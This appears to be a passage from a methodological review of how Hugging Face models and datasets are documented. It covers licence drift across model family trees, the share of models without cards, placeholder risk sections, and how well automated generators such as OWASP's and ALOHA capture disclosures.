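The first rate is based on only 58 links, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 18% to 40%. That interval also assumes the links are independent, although many share a dataset. The second rate is based on more data but is harder to interpret. The researchers confirmed that each application's code loads the model, but not that the project contains a copy of it, and many programs download a model only when someone runs them. A project that never distributes the model may have no duty to reproduce its notice, so 5.75% is a poor estimate of compliance.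 The researchers also counted a notice only if it appeared word for word, apart from punctuation and capitals, so they would have missed a reworded credit.

### Licences that change along the way

The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues examined a different problem they call licence drift, in which the licence label changes between a dataset and a model, or between a model and an application, and obligations disappear. Among links where they could classify the licences at both ends, 17.5% of 79,667 dataset-to-model links and 35.5% of 362,424 model-to-application links were in conflict by their rules.

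These rates depend heavily on the rules for deciding whether two licences conflict. The researchers used a compatibility matrix, a table showing whether each pair of licences is compatible. They extended an existing matrix to cover licences written for AI models, which often forbid certain uses. They repeated the count with two older matrices, one from an earlier study of AI models in software and one from the European Commission. For links from models to applications, the conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 1.1% and 3.2% respectively.

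Most of the disagreement comes from applications with a permissive licence that use a model with an AI-specific one, which account for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Without those cases the rate would be about 5%. The older matrices were not built for AI licences, so their low figures are not more accurate. But the researchers note that AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code is under a different licence. An application with an MIT label could therefore comply by including those terms in a separate file, which a comparison of labels would not show, so an overseer should treat the 35.5% as cases to check.

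### Trends in family trees

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 declared relationships and found that they differed in 15% of cases. They could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of changes moved down the ranking, from licences such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama towards permissive and copyleft ones. (A copyleft licence requires derivatives to stay under the same or compatible terms.) The Gemma licence obliges anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet when children of Gemma models change licence, they most often switch to Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of the Gemma agreement.

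Derivative models had shorter cards than their parents. On average, a parent's card was roughly twice as long, a difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers face pressure to spend less effort on documentation.

All of these results come from models whose owners declared a parent, and this selection alone could produce some of the trends. The clearest example is that models in family trees almost always have a card, while models outside them often don't. A child needs a card to declare its parent, so a child without one could not appear in a tree.

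The evidence for a rise in automatic text has a similar weakness. Some training libraries write the model card and fill in the parent at upload, so their users and their standard phrases will be overrepresented in the trees. Laufer and colleagues found these phrases in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantizations, and they also attribute this to the software. Templated cards could be much rarer than 30% among derivatives whose owners left the parent blank.

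Selection also helps explain why child models have shorter cards than their parents. A model becomes a parent when other people find it, understand it and build on it, and a good card makes that more likely. Comparing parents with children therefore partly compares successful releases with ordinary ones, and children would have shorter cards on average even if nobody's habits had changed. A fairer test would compare parents only with children that later became parents themselves.

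Selection could bias the licence counts in either direction. An owner who relabels a Gemma derivative as MIT has a reason not to name the parent, and if such owners leave it out, the declared pairs understate the drift. But if a popular library fills in both the parent and a default permissive licence, the declared pairs overstate it. An analyst could check for overstatement by repeating the count separately for each library. Checking for understatement would require identifying undeclared parents, which researchers have tried to do from the models' weights.

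The trees establish that tens of thousands of public models have a different licence from their declared parent. An overseer can use this without assuming anything about the rest of the Hub, because each pair is a specific case to examine.

### How many models have no card?

Published figures for the share of Hugging Face models without a model card range from about a third to over 60%. Most of the difference seems to come from a change in wording.

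The earlier count appears in an appendix to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024). They examined over 800,000 models and found that at least 36%, roughly 290,000, had no card. They then used a language model, Llama 3, to read the cards of the other 510,000 or so models, and about 35% of those cards contained nothing useful about the model's origins. Together, about 470,000 models, or 60%, had no card or an uninformative one. A card counted as uninformative if it lacked useful information about ancestry, even if it described the model's tests and limits in detail.

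The 2025 paper by Horwitz and colleagues states that over 60% of models have "no documentation at all", citing the 2024 paper and two others. A few pages later it describes this figure as the share of models without a model card, but elsewhere it gives that share as "over 50%". The 60% figure almost certainly restates the one in the 2024 paper, but counts models whose cards omit their ancestry as having no card.

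Laufer and colleagues' count supports this reading. They found no card for 33% of models in 2025, close to the 36% for 2024. It may once have been correct to say that more than half of models lacked a card, since *Studying AI Act Mentions* cites an older analysis by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half had one, but that was out of date by 2025. On a hub of 1.9 million models, the difference between 33% and 60% is about half a million models.

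In the 2024 appendix, Horwitz and colleagues report reading 500 randomly chosen cards and finding that many named only the original ancestor, not the immediate parent. They estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 informative cards named the parent. That would be at most about a fifth of all models, even counting parents named in the free text as well as the metadata.

### Counting models and counting downloads

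In the counts so far, a forgotten test upload counts as much as a model with millions of users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined only the 500 most downloaded models as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 had an explicit licence.

The fullest study of downloads is *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025). They used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day and excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models, less than half, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

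To collect details that metadata often lacks, four trained annotators with a background in computer science read the cards of the 200 most downloaded models of each week and, where necessary, the accompanying papers and code. These 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. For training data, the annotators recorded whether the developer had named the datasets and whether the public could obtain them.

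| Information | Share of all models | Share of the 500 most downloaded | Share of 2025 downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | 67.0% | 99.6% | not reported |
| Licence | 37.8% | 85.0% | 68.8% |
| Training data | 7.1% | not reported | 39.8% |

The two percentages in the last row differ in what they count and in how disclosures were found. The 7.1% is the share of models that name a dataset in a metadata field. The 39.8% is the share of downloads that went to models for which a person found named, public datasets in any document. Popular models may disclose more, and people may find disclosures that software misses, but these effects can't be separated using the two percentages alone. Checking the `datasets` field of the same 2,875 models would separate them and show directly how many disclosures a metadata search misses.

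Models with named, public training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. In their discussion, Longpre and colleagues describe this as a fall in models disclosing "any information" about training data. That overstates the fall, because some developers name datasets that are not public or describe their data only in general terms. The share of downloads going to models that disclosed nothing rose from 9.8% to 43.1%, so the share with some disclosure fell from about 90% to 57%.

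A coding rule may account for part of the fall. For a derivative model, the annotators considered only the data used to make the derivative, so a copy of Google's language model BERT that mentions no further data counts as "not disclosed", even though BERT's own training data is public. Quantized copies usually involve no new training, and their share of downloads rose from almost nothing to 12.2% in 2025. If every quantized model were counted as "not disclosed", excluding them would raise the 2025 figure for public data from 39.8% to about 45%, so most of the decline from 79.3% would remain.

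Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 audit used the opposite rule, under which a model inherits its ancestors' datasets. A quantized copy of BERT could therefore have a known dataset in one study and an undisclosed one in the other. Neither rule is wrong, but readers can't compare a registry's figures with others unless its maintainers state which rule they follow.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Longpre and colleagues note that automated software tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old Meta model that few people use. For some analyses, they therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's release. Their logs leave out models that owners had deleted by the time of the study.

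An overseer who wants to know how often people encounter undocumented models should weight models by recent downloads. In 2025, 31.2% of downloads were of models without a licence label, about half the share of all models that lacked one. Someone planning to run or repair a registry needs the count of all models, because each missing entry takes work to fill, even for an obscure model.

Neither is quite right for tracing a flaw. A model with few downloads can still have many descendants, and Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with children, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own. They propose adding up the downloads of a model and all its descendants. This total is a better guide to which missing links matter most, but it can include only descendants whose links somebody has already recorded or recovered.

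Checking compliance with a legal duty requires a list of the models it covers, each counted once. A high score weighted by downloads would not excuse a developer who left a little-used model undocumented. Comparisons between developers must also adjust for copies, because otherwise a company could raise its average by uploading hundreds of well-labelled quantizations of one poorly documented model.

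## Audits of what model cards and dataset documentation say

A model card's risks section may contain only the template's "more information needed" placeholder, so a count of filled-in fields does not measure whether the fields contain useful information. Several research groups have therefore examined the text itself, using keyword searches, language models or human readers. Their results vary widely, mostly because they chose different cards and used different criteria for what counted as an answer.

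### The Hub's cards in 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed all 32,111 model cards that were on the Hugging Face Hub on October 1, 2022. About 43% of the Hub's 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Software classified sections by searching their titles and text for keywords. For example, it marked a section that mentioned CO2 as being about environmental impact.

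| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues report that the method assigned 89.51% of sections to a category, and they offer this as evidence that it is reliable. However, the figure doesn't measure how many of those assignments were correct.

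They also grouped the sentences in each section by topic. Among Limitations sections, 30.1% discussed limits of the data, 27.2% discussed limits of the model and 11.6% contained a disclaimer, so at least 31% had none of the three. Only 26.9% of Evaluation sections appeared to give any results, but automated audits, like automated registries, can miss disclosures. This figure is probably too low because many owners put their test results in tables, which the program removed before it analysed the text.

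Text written by software can be informative. AutoNLP and AutoTrain, tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card, produced 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Those 542 sections report the model's carbon emissions, which few owners would have worked out themselves.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group.

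In the second batch, average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, so the holiday does not explain the difference well. The trial does not establish whether good cards attract users or whether the makers of popular models take more care with their cards.

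### Sections that are present but empty

By July 2024, the Hub had 461,181 model cards. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, and found such sections in 64,116 cards (14%). In 52,983 of these, the owner had left the template's request for details unchanged. Others only referred the reader to another card. Excluding both groups left 9,668 cards with real content about risks, or 2.1% of the total.

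The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out the individual risks because there was too much text to read by hand. Its output agreed with human readers on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. With so small a sample, the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%. Agreement may also be lower on new cards, because the researchers kept adjusting their instructions to GPT-4o until its answers matched the human ones.

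Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, reached almost the same result with a different method. They used a scanner built by Hugging Face staff to check which sections of the model cards had text, for 456,545 models that were on the Hub in June 2024 and ready for use. They then removed the placeholder sentences that common software libraries insert. Only 2.2% of the models, about 10,000, had any documentation of risks.

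The decline in risk sections is also much steeper when placeholders are excluded. Rao and colleagues report that the share of cards with a risk section fell only slightly, from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. The share with real content about risks was between 13% and 16% in 2022 (the paper gives two inconsistent totals) and fell by a factor of at least six. The number of such cards roughly doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. A registry that recorded only whether a section existed would have missed most of the decline in the share with real content.

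Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates of another, leaving 2,672 distinct texts. A copied warning can still be accurate, particularly for a quantized model that behaves much like its parent. It is less reliable for a fine-tuned model, because the new training may have removed some of the parent's faults or added others. Some of the original texts are also too vague to use, such as a warning that the model "makes mistakes".

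Smaller audits can assess quality more closely, but their results depend heavily on which cards they include. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), for example, covers 100 Hugging Face cards from a range of model types and sizes. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias and fairness, though often superficially. These cards were clearly much better documented than the Hub as a whole.

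*ES-Trace* (2026) reports scores from 0 to 5 for 26 cards of code-writing models, on 20 topics about the ethical sourcing of data and labour. The average was 1.77, and 55% of the 518 scores were zero. The scores above zero therefore averaged about 3.9, which suggests that these cards usually either left a topic out or covered it fairly well, rather than covering every topic thinly.

Even well-regarded cards have consistent gaps. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ten cards with 43 ethical requirements they compiled from published guidelines and documentation frameworks. They picked five cards at random from those earlier research had praised and five from the Hub's trending models. One author did most of the coding and another reviewed the categories. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, training process or results, and six assessed the risks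 of using the model. None described how the developers protected the model against attack or safeguarded the privacy of people in the data.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed manual audit, which covered the cards of 500 models for sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four student volunteers each checked 39 elements of every card, making about 78,000 judgements. They rated each element as fully available, partly available or absent, and the study used the majority rating. "Partly available" included information in the wrong section or in a linked paper, which a registry's software might miss.

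The readers found nothing about the training data for 68% of the models and nothing about bias, risks or limitations for 96%. Kadasi and colleagues do not report how often the readers agreed. Their rule was to mark an element "uncertain" if all four readers chose different labels, which cannot happen with only three labels. The paper does not explain how they settled two-to-two ties.

| Source | Sample | Reader | Share with text on risks or limitations |
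|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111 cards, 2022 | Keyword search | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 cards, 2024 | Keyword search | 14% |
| Rao and colleagues | The same cards, without templates and referrals | Keyword search and GPT-4o | 2.1% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, 2024 | Scanner, with placeholders removed | 2.2% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, 2024 | Four people | About 4% |

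### Whether poorly documented models differ from the rest

Most audits examine only the documents, so they cannot show whether undocumented models differ from documented ones. Kadasi and colleagues also ran the models, so they could compare how well models with full cards and models with nearly empty ones performed. This is the kind of outside evidence that missing-data theory requires.

The study began with 1,207 sentiment models that sort text into three classes and tested the 500 most downloaded on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. It grouped the texts as easy, ambiguous or hard according to how readily another model had learned them. It measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

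Kadasi and colleagues compared the models' ranking by documentation with their ranking by F1 using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between F1 and the share of fully documented elements was 0.23 for easy tweets, 0.22 for ambiguous tweets, and 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, for hard tweets. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for Amazon reviews and 0.15 for easy financial texts.

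These relationships are weak. If both rankings follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, a correlation of 0.23 means that the better-documented of two randomly chosen models is also the better performer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Still, the figures suggest that performance data are not missing completely at random. A registry with F1 scores only for the well-documented models would slightly overstate average performance.

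Popularity seems to account for most of the relationship. Documentation had a correlation of 0.62 with downloads, much stronger than its correlation with performance. Downloads in turn had a correlation of 0.27 with F1 on easy tweets. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates how closely documentation and performance would be related among models with similar downloads:

(0.231 − 0.619 × 0.270) / √[(1 − 0.619²) × (1 − 0.270²)] ≈ 0.08

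The published correlations for the other test sets also give values below 0.1. The calculation is rough because it applies a formula for linear relationships to ranks. But it suggests that performance may be close to missing at random once an analyst accounts for downloads, which a registry can easily record.

The tests could have distorted the result in either direction. For 23% of the models, the output labels had names such as "LABEL_0", and nothing explained which one meant positive. A tester who guesses wrong will record a low score for a sound model, so poor documentation could lower a model's measured performance even if the model is no worse than others.

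Mismatched languages would have the opposite effect, adding noise that hides a real relationship. Many of the 500 models are for languages such as Arabic, Russian or Indonesian, but the tweets are in English. Kadasi and colleagues cite a German model, 12th by downloads but 266th on easy tweets, as an example of a popular model that performs poorly. It may have scored low only because it was trained on German and tested on English.

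The same caution applies to the paper's claim that about 88% of owners overstate their models' performance. Some 60% of the models had no reported score to check. For the others, the researchers compared the owner's score on one dataset with their own result on another, and models usually do worse on unfamiliar data. On 1,000 Reddit comments, the average F1 was 0.41, against a reported average of 0.74. But the four students who labelled the comments often disagreed (their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which limits how well any model could score. A registry that copied the owners' scores would record them accurately but would be a poor guide to how the models perform on other text.

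None of these results measures safety. An F1 score does not show whether a model leaks private data, contains malicious code or treats groups of people unfairly. Only about 20 of the 500 models had any risk information, too few for a useful comparison with the rest. A sentiment model also outputs only one of three labels, so its risks differ from those of a chatbot that writes free text. The finding gives no reason to think that licence conflicts or concealed parent models are equally common among models with full and empty cards.

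There is some evidence that developers document risks less often for more capable models. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking of language models by their average accuracy on six tests. After adjusting for features such as size, popularity and the developer's team, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. For a model with the average chance of 8.7%, that would mean a fall to about 4%. Companies were also less likely than other developers to document risks.

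This result is less secure than one would expect from its p-value of 0.001. Only about 69 of the 789 models had risk documentation, and the analysis used 24 explanatory variables, which leaves about three documented models per variable. A common rule of thumb is ten. The researchers also included only models with known size and public training data, which excluded most of the leaderboard's 7,173 complete entries.

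A larger analysis in the same paper covers 7,092 models. Models that reported an evaluation had 2.5 times the odds of documenting their risks compared with those that didn't, so gaps in model cards tend to occur together. Models trained on medical data were no more likely than others to have a section on risks, even though errors in medicine can do more harm.

The two papers' findings are compatible. Kadasi and colleagues measured completeness across 39 elements, many of them technical, while Chakraborti and colleagues examined one section. A capable model's documentation can describe its training thoroughly but omit its risks. An overall completeness score would hide that omission, so an overseer concerned with safety should check the risk section separately.

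### Uploads that may need little documentation

Many gaps may be harmless, because people use the Hub to store course exercises, failed attempts and private experiments. An owner who is the only person to load a model hardly needs a list of its limitations.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* found that 96% of the sentiment models it sampled had no information on risks, but most of those models had almost no users. The sample included the 100 most downloaded of 1,207 sentiment models, which accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads, and 400 others. Among those 400 are models called "testing" and "my_model". One account uploaded at least sixteen with names that combine a "try" number and a "fold" number, which suggests repeated training runs on different slices of the same data.

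*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on the Hub. Of those who answered a question about incomplete documentation, 56% said that documentation at least sometimes felt unnecessary for the model, though only 15% said this was often or always the case. Time pressure was a much more common reason, and 64% said it was often or always a factor. Only 13% gave competitive concerns as a frequent reason, and 10% said that details of the base model were proprietary.

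These answers suggest that most blanks come from haste or indifference rather than concealment. But only about 7% of the people invited took part, and someone hiding a model's parent has little reason to answer a survey about it. Even if concealment is rare, it may be concentrated among commercially important models.

Test uploads are a good reason not to treat every blank in a model card as a failure, but they cannot explain the gaps in widely used models, which affect the most people. In 2022, 61 of the 100 most downloaded models with cards had no Limitations section that Liang and colleagues could detect.

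Liang and colleagues needed 40 minutes to write each model card. At that rate, writing cards for the roughly 613,000 models without one in the 2025 snapshot by Laufer and colleagues would take one person about 409,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work. Most of that effort would go to models with few or no users. A registry could instead let owners mark an upload as an experiment, then ask them for full documentation once other people start to use it or build on it.

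### Dataset documentation

A model's lineage includes its training data, so a registry that names a training dataset is only as informative as that dataset's documentation. Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found documentation for 1,925 datasets on Hugging Face, or 28.48%, compared with 39.62% of models. They used statistical analysis and card sorting, in which people group pieces of text by theme, and found that information on ethics and transparency was inconsistent for both datasets and models.

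Popular datasets also tend to have more complete cards. An audit of all 7,433 dataset cards then on Hugging Face found every recommended section filled in for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads. These figures measure whether the sections have text, so they are weak evidence of whether a reader could trace where the data came from.

*The Operationalization Gap* (Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß et al., 2026) examined 29,000 dataset descriptions from Hugging Face and the research data repository Zenodo. It checked them for three things, based on what the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, appears to expect of data documentation: someone accountable for the dataset, a statement of its origin, and a reference that lets a reviewer trace it. People labelled some of the descriptions, software trained by the researchers classified the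 rest, and people then reviewed selected cases.

Each of the three items appeared in some descriptions, but very few descriptions had all of them. Requiring all three produces low figures even when each item is fairly common. If each were present in 40% of descriptions, independently of the others, only 6.4% would pass. The requirement is reasonable for tracing, since a statement of origin is hard to verify without a reference to follow. But it is the researchers' interpretation of the law, and a dataset that fails the test may still comply.

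Datasets used to train models on Hugging Face had better documentation than others, but complete records were uncommon even among these. Sivizaca Conde and colleagues also found that completeness was more closely related to the attention a dataset received on the platform than to its use in models. A dataset that gets little attention can therefore be used to train many models and still have a poor record. As with models, download counts alone are a poor guide to which records to repair first.

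The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that traces datasets back to their sources, found that hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of the datasets it traced. Anyone can upload a copy of a dataset and may leave out the creator's terms. A registry that reads only the hosting site would then show a blank licence field, even if the creator had published a licence elsewhere.

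## Tests of machine-made records against fuller documentation

Comparing a registry's record with a fuller reading of the same model's documents can reveal disclosures that the software missed. The fuller reading may cover the whole model card, or also the papers and code repositories it links to. For the models tested, the comparison shows whether a blank field means that the maker disclosed nothing.

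### How the OWASP generator scores a record

The generator's developers introduced it at the RSAC 2025 security conference and later gave it to OWASP. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the tool helps teams understand where a model came from and how complete and trustworthy its documentation is. On the tool's web page, OWASP presents the completeness score as a measure of how well a model is documented.

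The program puts whatever information it recognises in a model's repository into the matching fields of the CycloneDX file. It sorts the expected fields into five categories and scores each one:

category score = (fields filled ÷ fields expected) × weight

Required fields, metadata and basic information about the model are worth 20 points each, the contents of the model card 30, and external references 10. The program adds the five scores and deducts penalties for missing fields that its designers consider critical or important. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the total by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing important fields reduce it by 5%, in addition to any other penalty.

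In July 2026, Erfan and colleagues published a study of 97,940 records made with this generator. They kept only models with more than 100 downloads, about 3.3% of the 2.9 million on the Hub. The table multiplies the average and lowest percentages they report for each category by that category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Average points | Lowest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
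| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Basic information | 20 | 81.8% | 16.35 | 14.30 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.85 | 1.80 |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% | 6.80 | 5.00 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 | 49.10 |

A 5% penalty lowers the average to 54.2, close to the reported mean of 54.31. The small difference is probably because some records were not penalized. The 269 best records scored 68.7, which almost none of them could have reached after losing 5%. The same penalty reduces the lowest total from 49.1 to 46.6, the lowest score in the study.

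Records earn most of those 46.6 points regardless of what the owner wrote. The generator fills in the four required fields, which describe the record itself, for example its file format and serial number. Half of the points for external references come from the model's web page and download location, which almost every record has. In the basic-information category, only the licence varied noticeably between records. It appeared in 73.1% of them, and that figure alone is enough to reproduce the category's average.

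A score with such a floor partly measures whether the generator ran successfully. The average record scored 54 out of 100, but it earned only 7.7 of the 53.4 points available above the floor, or 14%. A buyer could therefore misread the score as meaning that about half of the useful documentation exists.

The point values also poorly reflect what an overseer needs. After the 5% penalty, a link to a paper adds about 2.4 points and a licence about 2.7, and a placeholder description adds as much as a licence. The generator's checklist of fields, which OWASP lists among its main features, is more useful than the total because it at least shows which fields are blank.

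### Fields that were blank in every record

Of the 97,940 records, 99.99% had a description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 (0.2%) of the descriptions were meaningful. The rest were placeholder text. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics, were blank in every record.

Many owners do write about intended use. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) counted 699 sections titled "Uses", 587 titled "intended uses & limitations" and 343 titled "intended use" in the 10,000 most downloaded model cards. The two studies sampled at different times, but at least some of these models were very likely among the 97,940, so the generator almost certainly failed to extract the information.

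Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Yet much of their advice is for owners to write fuller cards, which would not help if the software cannot read them. They checked 100 records by hand against the generator's own score reports. This could confirm that they had copied the scores correctly, but could not find disclosures that the generator had missed.

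Some of the filled fields also look doubtful. Among models with both a dataset and a paper on record, 83.6% of those without a licence had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 37.0% of those with a licence. Owners who skipped the licence probably did not take so much more care over limitations. Template text is a more likely explanation, since most risk sections on the Hub contain only a template's placeholder, but the study did not examine the text of the entries.

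Many of the top-scoring records describe redistributed or quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A copy can get a high score by reproducing its parent's documentation, so the score is a poor measure of how well its creator documented their own changes.

### A hand check of blank fields

D'Avino and colleagues built a generator, ALOHA, and checked the fields it left blank against the model cards. ALOHA copies structured metadata and finds free text by its section title. Model owners often depart from Hugging Face's template, for example by writing "Overview" instead of "Model Description", so the researchers added the most common alternatives to ALOHA's rules.

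In February 2025, researchers ran ALOHA on a random sample of 312 of the 1,643 models with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. It filled 2,274 of 3,744 entries across twelve fields. The researchers then searched the models' cards for each of the 1,470 missing items.

For 1,141 of the blank entries (77.6%), the card did not contain the information. For another 317 (21.6%), the card did contain it, but ALOHA missed it because it was in a section that the software did not connect with the field. The remaining 12 (0.8%) were blank because the owner required users to accept conditions before seeing the card.

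These counts make it possible to estimate ALOHA's sensitivity for each field, assuming that the entries it filled were correct.

| Field | Found by ALOHA | In the card but missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 284 | 9 | 97% |
| Datasets | 88 | 30 | 75% |
| Intended uses | 77 | 33 | 70% |
| Description | 134 | 122 | 52% |
| Performance results | 41 | 101 | 29% |

Over all twelve fields, sensitivity was 88%, but this average includes easy fields such as the author's name, which the Hub supplies for every model. Reliability varies by field, so a blank licence field from ALOHA usually means that the card has no licence, but a blank for performance results is much weaker evidence that the card has none. ALOHA recorded performance results for 13% of these models, while the hand check found them for 46%.

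The same check casts more doubt on the OWASP generator's descriptions. People or software found a description in 256 of the 312 cards (82%). These models are more popular than most of the 97,940, but that can hardly explain the difference between 82% and 0.2%.

In the hand check, D'Avino and colleagues did not test whether the filled entries were correct, so ALOHA's specificity is unknown. They searched only the cards, so they would have counted a result published in a linked paper as missing information. They do not report how often different people agreed on why a field was blank. The check did not cover the `base_model` field, which ALOHA copies, so the results do not show how well the tool records lineage.

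Adding more section titles to the rules would help, but owners use many different ones. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, including 97 for usage information.

### Reading the documents that cards link to

*ES-Trace* (October 2026) measures what an audit misses by reading only the model card. The researchers started with the cards of 26 code-writing models and followed their links, for a total of 77 documents from ten publishers and others. They graded every document on the same 20 ethical-sourcing topics, including privacy, licensing, wages and energy use.

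The program starts with the card, then adds documents in three stages. It first follows links in the structured metadata to the publisher's own papers, dataset cards and organisation page. It then adds the publisher's documents mentioned in the card's text, and finally documents by other organisations. It does not follow links inside those documents.

The language model Gemma 4 31B reads each document and answers five yes-or-no questions about each topic. The first asks whether the document mentions the topic, and the second whether it says more than that someone considered the topic. The third asks whether it names a specific object, process or party, and the fourth whether an outsider could identify what it names. The fifth asks whether it gives something a reader can verify, such as a figure or a link. The score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". For each topic, the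 AI model being documented gets the highest score among its documents.

| Documents included | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Model card only | 1.77 |
| Plus the publisher's documents linked in metadata | 2.58 |
| Plus the publisher's documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| Plus documents by others | 2.82 |

Because only the highest score counts, an extra document can never lower a model's result. Some increase was therefore likely, and its size is more informative than the fact that it occurred. The share of scores at zero fell from 55% to 34%, so nearly four in ten of the zero scores based on cards alone had some evidence in other documents. Measured against the fuller reading, a search of cards alone had a sensitivity of about 68% for finding any evidence.

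Most of the improvement came from links in structured metadata, which software can follow without interpreting prose. A registry could therefore make this repair fairly easily, at least for models that have such links. The 26 models are official releases from established publishers, whereas only 13.5% of the records in the study by Erfan and colleagues link to a paper, so a typical upload may have little further documentation to consult.

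Some topics remained almost blank even after the program had read everything. The average score for working conditions rose from 0.15 to 0.54, and 85% of the models still had no evidence on the topic. The average for data quality and contamination checks, by contrast, rose from 0.50 to 2.46. A card that omits working conditions is therefore better evidence of non-disclosure than one that omits contamination checks.

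### The energy figure for OLMo 2

The model card for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of OLMo 2, an open language model from the research institute Ai2, links to a technical paper. The OWASP generator identifies the paper but does not extract its energy figure, and reports energy consumption as missing. *ES-Trace* points out that the paper gives 131 megawatt-hours (MWh) for pretraining OLMo 2 7B, along with emissions of about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

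The maker published the figure and linked to it, so the blank is entirely the software's error. However, the 131 MWh covers only the pretraining of the base model, and the record describes the Instruct version, which developers made by training the base model further. A careful entry would give 131 MWh for pretraining and leave the energy used in later training blank.

The same error could be common. Erfan and colleagues analysed 97,940 records, of which 13,228 link to a paper but only 19 have an entry for energy consumption. They did not check how many of the papers report energy use. Hugging Face has a metadata field for carbon emissions, but none of the 26 cards in *ES-Trace* used it, even though some of the models' papers gave emissions figures.

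### Apparent changes in openness

An overseer may also want to know whether developers are becoming more or less open. *ES-Trace* compares 16 pairs of successive releases and counts every change of at least three points on a topic. The cards alone showed 14 falls and 7 rises, which suggests that developers were becoming less open. After the program followed the links, there were 7 falls and 16 rises, which suggests the opposite.

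The two counts include 44 changes from 40 distinct cases, so only four cases had large changes in both. Reading more documents added new findings but also removed most of the earlier ones.

Thirteen rises did not show up in the cards, and all of them depended on technical papers. Two relied on a paper about a technique rather than the model itself. Excluding those two, rises still outnumber falls by 14 to 7. The pattern may have arisen because publishers put more detail in their papers and shortened their cards, which a card-only registry would record as a loss of openness.

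The error can also hide a real decline in reporting. None of the four OLMo cards contains evidence on emissions, so the cards show no change between releases. The papers for OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 report emissions, but the OLMo 3 paper does not.

Developers' rankings also changed. IBM's Granite family rose from sixth of ten to first. The last part of that rise came from dataset cards that other organisations had written. Google's CodeGemma fell from second to fifth, but the program missed CodeGemma's technical report even in the fuller reading, so the fall may partly be another extraction error.

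### Evidence attached to the wrong model

A registry that follows links can also credit one model with information about another. StarCoder2 comes in three sizes, and its paper reports emissions for only the two smaller ones. The card for the largest version, with 15 billion parameters, links to the same paper, so *ES-Trace* gave that version full marks for emissions.

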